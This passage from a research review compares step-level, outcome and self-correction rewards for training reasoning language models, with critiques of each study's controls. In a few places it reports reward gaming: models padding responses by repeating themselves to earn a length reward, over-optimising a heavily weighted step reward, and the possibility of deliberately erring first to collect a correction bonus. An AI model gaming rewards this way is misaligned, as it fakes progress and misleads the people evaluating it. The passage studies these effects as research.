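The TIPS study separately trained the same 4-billion-parameter chat model on solving problems. The model's ProcessBench score fell from 63.8 to 62.8, compared with 77.7 under TIPS. As with Chen and colleagues' smallest model, this control is weak because the training did little to improve solving either. Accuracy rose from 53.3% to 55.8% on one recent contest, AIME 2026, and fell from 36.4% to 33.3% on another. Feng and colleagues started from a base model, which had much more room to improve at both solving and judging.

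A model's ability to check reasoning can also fail to improve when its problem-solving improves a lot. In *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), reinforcement learning on five kinds of task at once raised a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 56.0% to 81.2%, yet the paper reports "a severe degradation" in the model's ability to verify reasoning. In *Guided Verifier* (2026), verification did not keep pace with reasoning during reinforcement learning on problems with images. A copy of the model fine-tuned as a verifier did better than even the last checkpoint from that training. The paper calls the two abilities "orthogonal", but its evidence doesn't show this, since a specialized model could verify better even if practice at solving problems helped somewhat.

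#### One's own work and another's

The results also depend on whose solutions the model judges. ProcessBench contains other models' work, while Chen and colleagues' main claim concerns a model's own answers. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared these two kinds of judging across 37 models and nine benchmarks. Within the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, they compared base models with versions the developer had trained further, partly with GRPO. The further-trained versions accepted more of their own wrong answers but were more useful as judges of other families' answers.

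Verifier gain measures the usefulness of checking as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. Part of the decline in self-checking occurs because fewer errors remain to reject as more answers are right. A judge that accepts 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones has a gain of about 20 points if half the answers are right, but only 5.5 points if 90% are. The rise in wrong answers accepted needs another explanation. Lu and colleagues found that judges accept more wrong answers when the solver's solutions resemble their own.

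The stronger models may also have already caught their easier mistakes while solving. Self-checking phrases appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from the DeepSeek-R1 family, but in only 1–2% of solutions from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A wrong answer that remains after a model has checked its own work is likely to contain an error that the model tends to miss. If this is right, practice at solving problems could improve a model's checking during a solution and still make it look worse at a separate check afterwards.

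#### From judging back to solving

Results also differ on whether learning to judge solutions improves solving. Under TIPS, the chat model's accuracy on AIME 2026 stayed at 53.3%, and the long-reasoning model's rose only from 80.0% to 80.8%. Duo and colleagues found a gain of about two points from training on judging alone. Chen and colleagues trained models to judge their own recent attempts for 1,000 steps, whereas TIPS used a fixed set of solutions for about 100 steps. A model may learn more about avoiding its current mistakes by practicing on them, but none of these studies varied whose solutions the model judged while keeping the amount of training the same.

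## Step-level rewards compared with final-answer rewards

A model that can judge individual steps could supply a process reward while another model learns to solve problems, but accurate judgements would not guarantee a better solver. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) compared verifiers trained on human labels for each step with verifiers trained only on final answers. As Gan and colleagues note, the step scores were used to rank finished solutions. The model that wrote those solutions did not learn from either verifier, so the paper did not test whether step-level rewards produce a better solver.

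### What a fair comparison holds equal

To test a step reward in training, researchers train two copies of a model and give one of them an outcome reward. Ideally, nothing else that could affect the result would differ:

- the starting model, including any habits it picked up in fine-tuning
- the training problems
- the training compute, including the cost of scoring the steps
- the number of answers sampled for each question
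- the maximum response length, since a model needs room to correct itself
- the effort spent on tuning each method, especially its learning rate
- the number of repeated runs, since two runs with the same reward can end several points apart
- the information in the reward

A step reward built from worked solutions or a stronger model's judgements contains information that a final answer alone lacks. Any gain over final-answer rewards could therefore come from that information rather than from scoring individual steps. A developer who has worked solutions could also fine-tune the model on them.

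### A ten-point gain on school mathematics

The largest gain reported here is in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, which used GRPO to train a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on the school math problems in GSM8K. The model solved 63.7% of the test problems when rewarded only for steps and 53.8% when rewarded only for the final answer. Mixed rewards with 90%, 50% and 10% of the weight on steps gave 61.1%, 57.4% and 49.3%.

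All these runs used the same problems, settings and number of updates, with five answers per question, but their rewards contained different information. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. In the baker's rolls example, it would give credit for both 144 and 49, whereas the outcome reward would check only 49. A model this small may benefit greatly from a reward that specifies the intermediate numbers. The study did not fine-tune a copy of the model on the same reference solutions, so we can't tell whether rewarding matches was the best way to use them.

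Each score also comes from a single training run. The gap of about 132 of the 1,319 test problems is too large to be explained by the choice of test problems, but another run of the same training might have given a different result. Compared with the outcome reward, putting 10% of the weight on steps lowered accuracy by more than 4 points, while putting 50% on them raised it by almost 4. The study suggests that the two signals conflicted in the 10% mixture, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain the pattern.

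The untrained model scored 33.1%, but it had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The gains over this baseline therefore include any improvement that came just from writing out the steps.

The abstract reports that process-only training also produced more valid steps and solution lengths closer to the reference, but the detailed results show the opposite. On a sample of 45 questions, 10 of the process-only model's solutions (22%) had valid reasoning, compared with 18 (40%) of the outcome-only model's, a difference that could be due to chance. Solution lengths differed from the reference by an average of 6.49 steps for the process-only model and 3.64 for the outcome-only model. The abstract's description fits the 90% mixture better, since 60% of its solutions were valid and its average length deviation was 3.49 steps.

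Only 64% of the process-only model's steps in this sample matched the reference, compared with 77% for the outcome-only model and 79% for the untrained one, even though the process-only model was trained with a reward for matching. This kind of reward also penalises a model for an error it later corrects, as the baker's example showed, but the study did not count corrections.

### Step rewards learned from final answers

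PRIME is a method that derives step rewards without any such extra information. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, train a second language model alongside the solver, using only the knowledge of which complete solutions were right. The reward for each token is

r_t = β log(P_scorer / P_reference)

P_scorer is the probability the second model gives to the token, P_reference is the probability given by a fixed reference model, and β is 0.05. If the scorer gives "144" a probability of 0.4 and the reference model gives it 0.2, the token's reward is 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035. The token rewards add up to a score for the whole solution, and training raises this score for correct solutions and lowers it for wrong ones. Tokens more typical of correct solutions therefore get higher rewards.

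This scorer resembles the regression in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, which also infers step rewards from totals. With either method, the totals can be accurate even if the method attributes an error to the wrong step. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which proposed this kind of scorer, found no further improvement from adding step labels. Those labels were generated automatically, so the finding may not apply to careful human labels.

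Cui and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, then trained copies of it with and without the token rewards. Their main outcome-only baseline was RLOO, an algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for the other answers to the same question. After 240 steps, PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for the baseline.

Each PRIME step took about 28% longer because PRIME also trains the scorer. It needed 40% as many steps as the baseline to reach the same reward on the training problems, so Cui and colleagues conclude that it is about twice as fast. Its advantage on the benchmarks appears smaller. In the time the baseline took for 240 steps, PRIME could have completed about 187. PRIME averaged 36.5% at step 160 and 41.0% at step 240, so if it improved steadily between those steps, it scored about 38.0% at step 187. It would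 then lead the baseline by about one point at equal time, compared with four points at equal steps.

This estimate is rough because PRIME's average had dipped slightly between steps 80 and 160. In longer training, PRIME still led by 3.7% after 800 steps, when an early head start alone would probably have faded. In another test, with 16 answers per question instead of four, the lead was about 4.4%.

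With GRPO, the algorithm used in most studies of this question, the average rose less, from 36.1% to 37.8%. More than half of that increase came from AIME 2024, where the gain was equivalent to solving two more of the 30 problems. Scores fell on two of the seven benchmarks. Cui and colleagues give no error bars for these averages.

PRIME's results also support one of DeepSeek's reasons for avoiding learned scorers. A scorer trained beforehand on 500,000 extra examples and then frozen became less accurate as the solver changed, while scorers that kept learning from the solver's latest answers became more accurate. PRIME can keep updating its scorer because it needs no new step labels.

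PRIME could have been a good test of error recovery. Before reinforcement learning, the solver was fine-tuned on 230,000 examples that included an action called VERIFY, for checking the work, and one called PIVOT, for changing strategy when an approach fails. Cui and colleagues did not report whether the token rewards made either action more frequent or more successful.

### What step scores cost

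Researchers can also score a step by having the model continue from before and after it and comparing how often the continuations succeed. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, split each solution into six segments and sampled four continuations at each of the five cuts. If three of the four continuations from before a segment succeeded but only one of the four from after it did, the segment's credit was 0.25 − 0.75, or −0.5. A segment that repaired an error would earn positive credit, so this reward should favour recovery. Like PRIME, it uses no information beyond final answers.

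Singh and colleagues compared the step reward with outcome-only GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using problems from MATH. After equal numbers of updates, the model trained with the step reward scored 1.5 percentage points higher. It scored 7.8 points lower at equal training time and 14.3 points lower at equal tokens. The continuations made up 91% of all the text generated in training, so outcome-only GRPO could make 584 updates with the same number of tokens that allowed only 50 with the step reward. The gap was smaller at equal time than at equal tokens because generating continuations in large batches is faster than training on them.

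Using one continuation per cut instead of four reduced the deficit to 2.2 points at equal time and 6.8 at equal tokens. In a longer experiment, four variants of the step reward were trained for as long as the outcome reward took to use up its token budget. All four trailed the outcome reward, the closest two by 1.1 points and the worst by 5.2. For one of the closest two, the difference could have been chance.

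These comparisons control for chance much better than the others. Singh and colleagues ran 1,668 runs, fixed their main hypotheses in advance, and used 5 to 24 random seeds for most comparisons of step rewards on this model. At equal tokens, the same reward also trailed by 8 to 10 points on three Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

A scorer that needed less compute did not solve the problem either. It predicted success from the model's internal activations, which required no continuations but added about 24% to training time. One version finished 0.7 points ahead of the outcome reward when both used the same number of tokens, but 0.7 points behind when both trained for the same time. Cui and colleagues likewise found no benefit from a model that predicts the final reward, although PRIME's token rewards did help. Singh and colleagues tried a reward similar to PRIME's and accuracy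 fell sharply, but they used the solver in place of PRIME's separately trained scorer, so their test was not a reproduction of PRIME.

#### When accurate step scores do harm

In another experiment, Singh and colleagues greatly increased the weight of the step reward. Greedy accuracy (accuracy when the model always picks its most probable next token) fell from 25% to 12% during training. The step scores' contribution to each update still pointed in almost the same direction as a separate estimate of how to improve accuracy, so the scores had not become misleading. Singh and colleagues suspect that the model over-optimised the step reward.

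DeepSeek had worried that a model would exploit the mistakes of a learned scorer. The step scores here came from actual success rates, but giving them too much weight still did harm. At low weights, the results were equivalent to those of the outcome reward within 3 points. A 43-run search on the larger Qwen2.5-7B also found no step-reward setting with a higher average gain than the outcome reward.

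#### How much tuning the baseline can matter

Singh and colleagues also tested a method that selects training questions of medium difficulty, which raised the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B by 1.9 points over ordinary GRPO. Doubling the learning rate of ordinary GRPO raised accuracy by just as much. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, keeping the rate doubled throughout training lowered accuracy, but starting at double and gradually decreasing it brought ordinary GRPO within half a point of the selection method. A gain of one or two points, which is the size of PRIME's gain with GRPO, is therefore weak evidence for a new method if the baseline was run at only one learning rate.

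The main weakness of this study for our purposes is the short length of the solutions. Most runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B allowed 380 tokens, and 73% of the untrained model's solutions reached that limit. Part of what the models learned was to finish within the limit. They had little room to go back and try again, so a step reward that favours recovery may have had little recovery to reward. The longer experiment allowed 768 tokens, still far fewer than reasoning models normally use.

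### Scoring steps that break and repair a solution

Gan and colleagues' scorer, described in the first section, estimates the probability that each step breaks sound reasoning or repairs unsound reasoning. They used it to train Qwen3-4B on 8,000 mathematics problems. Following *VeriGate*, they applied the scorer's rewards only when all eight answers to a question were wrong, and used the outcome reward alone in all other cases. Without the scorer, GRPO would learn nothing from those all-wrong questions, which are also where a rare recovery would be most useful.

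The model trained with the scorer averaged 65.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 63.0% for the model trained with the outcome reward alone. All of the improvement came from AIME, where accuracy was 38.9% instead of 23.3%. On the other five benchmarks, the average was 70.7% with the scorer and 70.9% without it.

The AIME result is probably based on few answers. Gan and colleagues say they averaged over 16 answers per problem, but all nine AIME scores in the comparison are rounded multiples of 1/90. That would be a strange coincidence with so many answers, and would make more sense if each score came from 90 answers in total. The improvement would then be 14 more right answers.

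The quality of the step scorer seems to matter more than whether one is used. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM gave an average of 63.3%, barely above the outcome reward. A scorer trained only on human step labels, with no link between one step and the next, gave 59.0%, slightly below the untrained solver's 59.2%.

#### What the repair estimate adds

Gan and colleagues tested the scorer's parts by removing them one at a time. Removing the repair probability, which allows an unsound solution to become sound again, lowered the average after reinforcement learning from 65.4% to 63.2%, close to the result for the outcome reward alone. In beam search, where the scorer decides which partial solutions to continue, accuracy fell from 72.2% to 68.9%.

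Gan and colleagues also varied how they trained the scorer. After reinforcement learning, the average was 59.8% with a scorer trained only on step labels and 61.6% with one trained only on final answers. It was 64.2% when they kept the final-answer labels but didn't use them to train the scorer's estimates for earlier steps. They report only averages for these tests, so the AIME problems may account for much of each difference.

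It is also uncertain whether the scorer recognises repairs. The formula for updating the score is

s_t = repair + (1 − break − repair) × s_(t−1)

Here s_t is the estimated probability that the reasoning is sound after step t. The term in brackets had a median of 0.092 across the steps Gan and colleagues examined, so changing the earlier reasoning from certainly unsound to certainly sound would typically raise the new score by only about 0.09. The scorer reads the whole solution so far, so a high repair probability may often mean that the solution looks sound now, whether or not the latest step corrected anything.

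However, the repair probability was generally higher at steps that a judge model had labelled as repairs than at steps where an error remained. We would expect the same of any good estimate of soundness. A better test would compare real repairs with ordinary correct steps that leave an earlier error in place.

The comparison with the outcome reward is also unequal in information and compute. The scorer learned from a fifth of PRM800K (a large set of human step labels) and from final-answer labels that a 72-billion-parameter model had helped to filter. Gan and colleagues gave each solver the same training budget, but that budget excluded the compute used to train the scorer.

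### Rewarding progress within a response

The studies so far compare accuracy, but a step reward might also teach a model to waste fewer tokens. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, designed a reward for this purpose, called MRT. They divide a response into segments, often at words such as "wait" or "alternatively". After each segment, they make the model stop reasoning and answer several times, which gives its chance of success at that point. The segment's progress is the change in that chance:

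progress = success rate after the segment − success rate before it

MRT adds this measure of progress to the outcome reward. Suppose the model in the baker's example would answer correctly 10% of the time just before "wait" and 90% of the time after recalculating 6 × 24. The correction would have a progress of +0.8, while rechecking an answer that was already right would have a progress near zero. An outcome reward alone would treat both passages alike if the final answers were right.

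A model would gain nothing by making errors just to repair them. If the false product had lowered the model's chance of success from 90% to 10%, that segment's progress would have been −0.8, which would have cancelled out the later gain. Over a whole response, the changes add up to the model's final chance of success minus its initial chance.

#### Small gains in accuracy, larger gains per token

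Qu and colleagues compared MRT with GRPO on two models with 1.5 billion parameters that already wrote long reasoning. DeepScaleR-1.5B started at an average of 54.5% on five mathematics benchmarks and reached 55.0% with GRPO and 55.9% with MRT. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 started at 44.9% and reached 46.0% with GRPO and 47.1% with MRT. Qu and colleagues accurately describe MRT's gains as two to three times those from GRPO, but the ratios compare very small numbers. If GRPO had improved DeepScaleR by 1.0 point instead of 0.5, that model's ratio would have been 1.4 instead of 2.8.

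MRT's savings in tokens were clearer. It was 1.2 to 1.6 times as token-efficient as GRPO, measured by comparing the accuracy of a majority vote over several sampled answers with the total number of tokens used. In training, both methods produced responses of around 5,000 tokens, with MRT's only slightly shorter, so the efficiency gain did not come mainly from shorter responses. A direct penalty on length shortened responses more but lowered DeepScaleR's accuracy to 50.8%.

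MRT needs extra computation in training because it samples answers from partial responses. For that reason, Qu and colleagues left a 7-billion-parameter model out of their reinforcement learning experiments. They expect MRT to do better than final-answer rewards even with the same total compute, but they did not test this. The results from Singh and colleagues are a reason to doubt it, although they concern shorter solutions and a different sampling scheme.

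#### A format built around backtracking

One MRT experiment comes close to testing error recovery. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models to write a complete solution, identify a faulty step and revise from that step. They then trained the 3-billion-parameter version with either GRPO or MRT and tested it on AIME problems from 1989 to 2023. When the model repeated the cycle of finding a faulty step and revising many times, MRT matched GRPO's accuracy with 1.6 times fewer tokens.

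This suggests that rewarding progress made the cycle of attempts and revisions more efficient. However, the results combine everything that affects the vote, including better first attempts, so they do not show what share of errors the model found, what share of those it fixed, or what share of right answers it changed to wrong ones. Fine-tuning had also already taught the model the format of backtracking, so the experiment tests how well the model used a habit it already had.

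### Accuracy, training speed and token use

The table gives the differences in accuracy between step rewards and outcome rewards, in percentage points.

| Step reward | Starting model | Difference | Held equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with reference steps | Qwen2.5-0.5B | +10.0 | Updates |
| PRIME with RLOO | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +4.1 | Updates |
| PRIME with GRPO | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +1.7 | Updates |
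| Break-and-repair scorer | Qwen3-4B | +2.4 | Solver's training budget |
| MRT | DeepScaleR-1.5B | +0.9 | Training problems |
| MRT | 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | +1.1 | Training problems |
| Four continuations per cut | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | +1.5 | Updates |
| Four continuations per cut | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | −7.8 | Training time |

Every positive accuracy result in the table leaves out at least some of the resources needed to score the steps. PRIME is the best candidate for a real advantage, since its rewards contain no extra information and its lead persisted in longer training, but no test has compared it with a retuned baseline over repeated runs of equal training time. Step scores can clearly help when they contain extra information, as the exact checker's did on Zhang, Neubig and Yue's artificial word problems. No comparison in the table uses a model with more than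 7 billion parameters, so the results do not show what step rewards would add to a model the size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

Models often learn more per update from step rewards, but training speed also depends on how long each update takes. PRIME's 28% overhead is small enough that it could still save time overall. Sampling four continuations at every cut takes so much computation that it is better to use that computation for more updates with an outcome reward, at least for the small models and short solutions tested.

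Only MRT provides direct evidence that step-level rewards save tokens. Its reward measures whether each segment was useful, and other step rewards may increase token use instead. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, the process-only model deviated further from the reference length than the outcome-only model, and the paper describes its reasoning as overly verbose despite the penalty for long solutions.

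None of these studies counted how many of its own errors a model noticed and repaired after each kind of training. MRT's backtracking experiment comes closest. Gan and colleagues tested whether their scorer could recognise repairs, but not whether the solver made more of them. A step reward may improve accuracy by preventing errors, in which case recovery would become less common even as the model improved.

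## Rewards for correction and self-checking compared with final-answer rewards

A recovery-aware reward that works as intended should increase both a model's accuracy and the number of errors it repairs. Most studies report accuracy, but few count repairs. The most detailed counts are also the oldest, and come from a Google DeepMind study that appeared four months before DeepSeek-R1.

### Why a second attempt did not teach correction

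Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer each MATH problem twice. After the first attempt, whether it was right or wrong, they told the model that its solution might contain an error and asked it to correct any error and rewrite the solution. Before they trained the model to self-correct, its accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second.

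One experiment used reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct second answer. Because this objective did not directly train the first attempt, the researchers expected the model to get better at correcting itself. Instead, both attempts improved together, and the gap between them did not widen. The model quickly learned to leave its answer unchanged much of the time.

Kumar and colleagues explain this by noting that two strategies can earn equal reward on the training problems. A model can learn to repair its first answer, or to get the first answer right and then repeat it. Only repair would help on new problems where the first attempt fails, but the reward does not favour it.

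The untrained model's results suggest another reason. It changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected about 10% of its wrong ones. Repeating every first answer would have raised its final accuracy by 11.2 points, while doubling its corrections would have raised it by only 4.6. An outcome reward therefore encouraged the model to stop revising much more strongly than it encouraged better revisions.

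The researchers had first tried supervised fine-tuning, which had similar problems. When they fine-tuned the model on its own successful revisions, it still changed many right answers to wrong ones, and only 41.2% of its second attempts were right. In another version, they trained the model on wrong answers paired with right ones. It got better at correcting a fixed set of the original model's answers, but worse at correcting its own new answers. When they added pairs in which both answers were right, the model no longer corrected any wrong answers or made any right answers wrong on its second attempt.

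### A bonus for improving between attempts

Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first rewards a right second answer while a penalty keeps the first answers close to the original model's. The model cannot earn much by improving its first attempt, so it has to learn to change its answers. The second stage rewards right answers on both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

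Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a constant, preferably above 1. With α = 2, the total reward is 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 2 for two right answers, 0 for two wrong answers, and −1 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. A model could in principle earn more by deliberately giving a wrong answer first and then correcting it, but first attempts became more accurate during training.

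The table compares SCoRe with versions that lack one of its parts, on 500 test problems.

| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 |
| Reward for a single answer | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| Second stage only, with bonus | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| Both stages, no bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| Both stages, with bonus (SCoRe) | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |

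SCoRe raised final accuracy by 23.0 points over the untrained model, but only 1.2 of those points came from extra repairs. The model repaired 29 wrong first answers, up from 23, which raised the share it fixed from about 10% to 14.5%. Better first answers contributed 7.4 points. The model also changed fewer correct first answers to wrong ones (7, down from 79), which contributed 14.4 points.

The version without the bonus is the fairest outcome-only baseline because it had the same first stage and a similar training budget. Its final accuracy was 1.8 points below SCoRe's, a difference of nine problems, which could be partly chance. The results do not show whether the difference came from correcting more wrong answers or from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones.

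The first stage also based its reward only on whether the second answer was correct. An outcome reward can therefore teach a model to gain from a second attempt if something stops it from improving the first attempt instead. The model had largely learned this ability without the bonus, which strengthened it.

The second attempt takes extra computation, which a developer could instead use for more first attempts. Kumar and colleagues compared the two uses, allowing 32 solutions per problem in each case. Taking the most common of 32 independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while writing 16 solutions and correcting each one raised it by 10.5 points.

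Repairs mattered much more in programming. The researchers trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of problems and tested it on another, HumanEval. After training, the accuracy of its first answers fell slightly, from 53.7% to 52.4%, but the accuracy of its second answers rose from 56.7% to 64.6%. The share of problems it repaired rose from 7.9% to 15.2%, which accounts for almost all of the gain in second-answer accuracy. The researchers report no HumanEval results for outcome-only reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much of this improvement required the bonus.

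SCoRe also tests a narrower ability than the one seen in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The researchers trained its model for only one round of revision, in which it revises a complete answer when prompted, so SCoRe doesn't test whether the model can stop and check its work without being prompted.

### Outcome and process rewards after the same fine-tuning

In *S2r*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) taught models to check and revise their answers within a single response. They fine-tuned three models on about 3,100 to 4,600 examples each. Each example contained up to four attempts, each followed by a verdict. An "incorrect" verdict was followed by another attempt, and a "correct" one ended the response. The wrong attempts came from the model itself, but the researchers trained it to write only the verdicts, including those on wrong attempts, and the final right solution.

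They then trained copies of each fine-tuned model with two different rewards. The outcome reward was +1 if the last attempt was right and −1 if it was wrong. The other reward gave +1 for every correct attempt and accurate verdict, and −1 for every wrong attempt and inaccurate verdict. This second reward is both a process reward and a recovery-aware one.

In the baker's rolls example, suppose the model answers 29, labels it incorrect, then answers 49 and labels it correct. The outcome reward gives +1 to the whole response. The action-by-action reward gives −1 to the first attempt and +1 to each of the other three actions. Training then compares each action only with actions that followed the same sequence of rewards. For instance, it compares the second attempt with other attempts that followed one wrong answer and one accurate verdict, so the second attempt is not penalized for the earlier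 error.

The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Fine-tuning only | Then outcome reward | Then reward for each attempt and verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.7% | 40.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 42.4% | 44.1% | 44.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 59.3% | 62.4% | 62.0% |

Explicitly rewarding checks and corrections did not produce higher accuracy than the outcome reward. It may not have lowered accuracy either, since the largest difference is 2.1 points, for Llama, and about half of that comes from three problems on AMC 2023, a set of 40 competition problems.

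In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewarding each action improved the overall accuracy of the model's verdicts on its own answers more than rewarding only the outcome did. The outcome reward more consistently improved two measures that bear directly on the final answer: the share of wrong answers the model flagged and the share of approved answers that were right. Ma and colleagues suggest that the action-by-action reward encouraged accurate verdicts everywhere, even where they didn't affect the result.

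With either reward, that model also corrected a larger share of its wrong first answers and changed a smaller share of its right ones to wrong. So an outcome reward can improve error recovery itself once the model has learned to check and retry. Kang and colleagues found little such improvement in two other models trained with reinforcement learning. The format may explain the difference, because the *S2r* models must judge every answer and try again if they judge it wrong.

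The experiment did not include a copy of the model trained with an outcome reward but without the fine-tuning on checks and retries, so it cannot show how much that fine-tuning contributed to the final accuracy. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same amount of long reasoning from another model, QwQ-32B-Preview, gave an average of 58.4%, nearly the same as the 59.3% from fine-tuning on checks and retries. The researchers did not apply reinforcement learning to the version trained on QwQ-32B-Preview's reasoning.

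#### Checking by solving again

Ma and colleagues also compared two ways of writing the checks. By default, models usually checked an answer by solving the problem again. The researchers could instead ask for a check that did not re-solve it, such as substituting the answer back into the question.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, checking by re-solving the problem approved 91.2% of correct first answers and caught 56.7% of wrong ones. The other method approved only 82.8% of the correct answers but caught 68.0% of the wrong ones. The researchers used this second method for all their training examples because its error rates on correct and wrong answers were closer together, although it was less accurate overall.

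The better choice depends on how often the first answer is right. If 80% of first answers are right, the method that avoids re-solving catches about 2.3 more wrong answers per 100 problems but also flags about 6.7 more right ones. In this format, a flagged right answer only triggers another attempt, which may well be right again, so false alarms lower accuracy less than they would if the model discarded the answer.

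### Rewarding a model for judging its own answers

*S2r* starts from models that can already check their own solutions. *Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) instead applies reinforcement learning directly to base models, so prior fine-tuning does not confound the comparison. Its method, RISE, trains a model to solve problems and judge its own solutions at the same time.

For each batch of problems, the model writes solutions, and a program scores each one 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong one, and −1 for an answer without the required box around it. The model then receives some of its own solutions, along with the scoring rules, and predicts their scores. Training rewards accurate predictions as well as right answers. The outcome-only baseline used the same 8,523 MATH problems and the same settings but omitted the score-prediction task.

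The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Size of Qwen2.5 base model | Solving, outcome only | Solving, with RISE | Judging, outcome only | Judging, with RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 24.0% | 24.4% | 26.8% | 74.5% |
| 3 billion | 32.5% | 33.5% | 35.8% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 41.7% | 42.9% | 46.6% | 69.2% |

The models became much better at judging but barely better at solving. For the two larger models, most of the gain in solving came from AMC 2023, where accuracy rose by about 5 points. The baseline also trained on slightly smaller batches, since judging added 12.5% to the batch size.

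The improvement in judging is real but smaller than it looks. The outcome-only models' verdicts were accurate only 3 to 5 percentage points more often than their answers were right, as we would expect from a judge that approves nearly everything. Only 24.4% of the smallest RISE model's answers were right, so a judge that called every answer wrong could have been accurate up to 75.6% of the time, slightly more than the model's own 74.5%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, such a judge would have been accurate at most 57.1% of the time, well below the model's 69.2%.

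The smallest model learned to do more than call every answer wrong. On MATH500, where 54.6% of its answers were right, its verdicts were accurate 75.9% of the time. But on the four harder benchmarks, its verdicts were less accurate than calling every answer wrong would have been, setting aside any answers that lacked a box.

RISE's verdicts helped choose among several answers. With eight answers per problem and votes weighted by the model's own scores, the 7-billion-parameter RISE model reached 49.8%, compared with 48.3% for the outcome-only model. This method takes more computation because the model must judge every answer separately.

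#### Whether judging led to repairs

Liu and colleagues also looked for checks in the solutions. After RISE training, slightly more responses contained words such as "verify" and "recheck". The accuracy of these responses was 1.7 to 6.5 percentage points higher than that of similar responses from the outcome-only models. These figures do not measure how often a check changed an answer, because they include responses in which a check only confirmed it.

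The example in the RISE paper asks for the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The outcome-only model answers 222 and checks only that it is divisible by 2 and 3, although a multiple of 30 must also end in 0. The RISE model answers 2220 and checks it properly, but its answer was already right before the check.

Earlier studies of judging left open whether it matters whose solutions a model judges. One experiment addressed this by replacing the model's current solutions with a fixed set from the finished outcome-only model, while keeping the amount of judging the same. The model solved problems about as accurately but became much worse at judging its own answers. Practice on current mistakes therefore seems to improve self-checking, without a clear benefit for solving.

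As the earlier theoretical calculation implied, a model gains little from recognising more of its wrong answers if it can't produce better ones. Chen and colleagues found similarly small gains from alternating between judging and solving.

Rewarding self-knowledge might still speed up training. Kim, Jang and Yang (2025), in *Verifying Meta-Awareness via Predictive Rewards in Reasoning Models*, reward a model for accurate predictions about its own problem-solving. They report that the model matched GRPO's performance 1.28 times as fast. This speedup does not show whether the model corrected more errors.

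### Rewarding longer responses

A simpler idea is to reward a model for writing more and let it find its own use for the extra space. Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, gave a right answer 80% of the weight in the reward and an "exploration" score the other 20%. In one version, the exploration score depended only on length:

exploration score = −C / number of tokens

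With C as a positive constant, lengthening a response from 500 to 1,000 tokens raises this score by C/1,000, while lengthening it from 5,000 to 5,500 raises it by only C/55,000. The reward therefore encourages the model to lengthen short responses but has little effect on long ones. It is not strictly a recovery-aware reward because it gives no credit for finding an error.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's responses did not grow longer during training on MATH with an outcome reward alone, and the researchers saw no backtracking or checking. With the length reward, responses grew and both behaviours appeared. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's responses grew under the outcome reward alone in mathematics, but not in programming.

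At least one of the examples shows a real recovery. In a geometry problem, the Llama model calculates that one side of a rectangle has length zero, identifies this as impossible, and traces the contradiction to two inconsistent expressions several steps earlier. It then reaches the right answer, 141. In another example, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gets a value that should be a whole number but is not, rechecks its calculations and finds a mistake.

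These results show that an outcome reward does not always make a model write out checks of its work, but not that the length reward improved accuracy. Ye and colleagues measured search by response length, which a length reward would increase even if the extra text were useless. Some models learned to get the reward by repeating themselves, so the researchers also tried an exploration score from GPT-4o, which rated effort and creativity without considering whether the answer was right.

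The outcome-only version may also have been at a disadvantage. Training penalized all the models at each token for drifting from their starting point, so longer responses tended to get a larger total penalty. The length reward offset this. An outcome-only run without the penalty might have produced longer responses too.

The accuracy results don't include a comparison model trained with only an outcome reward. Llama scored 50.6% on MATH500 initially, 70.2% after fine-tuning on another model's long reasoning, and 73.4% after reinforcement learning with an exploration reward, so most of its improvement came from imitating the other model. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had no such fine-tuning, improved from 13.3% to 23.3% on AIME 2024, a gain of three problems out of 30. An ordinary outcome reward might have improved both models as much.

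### Agents that act over many steps

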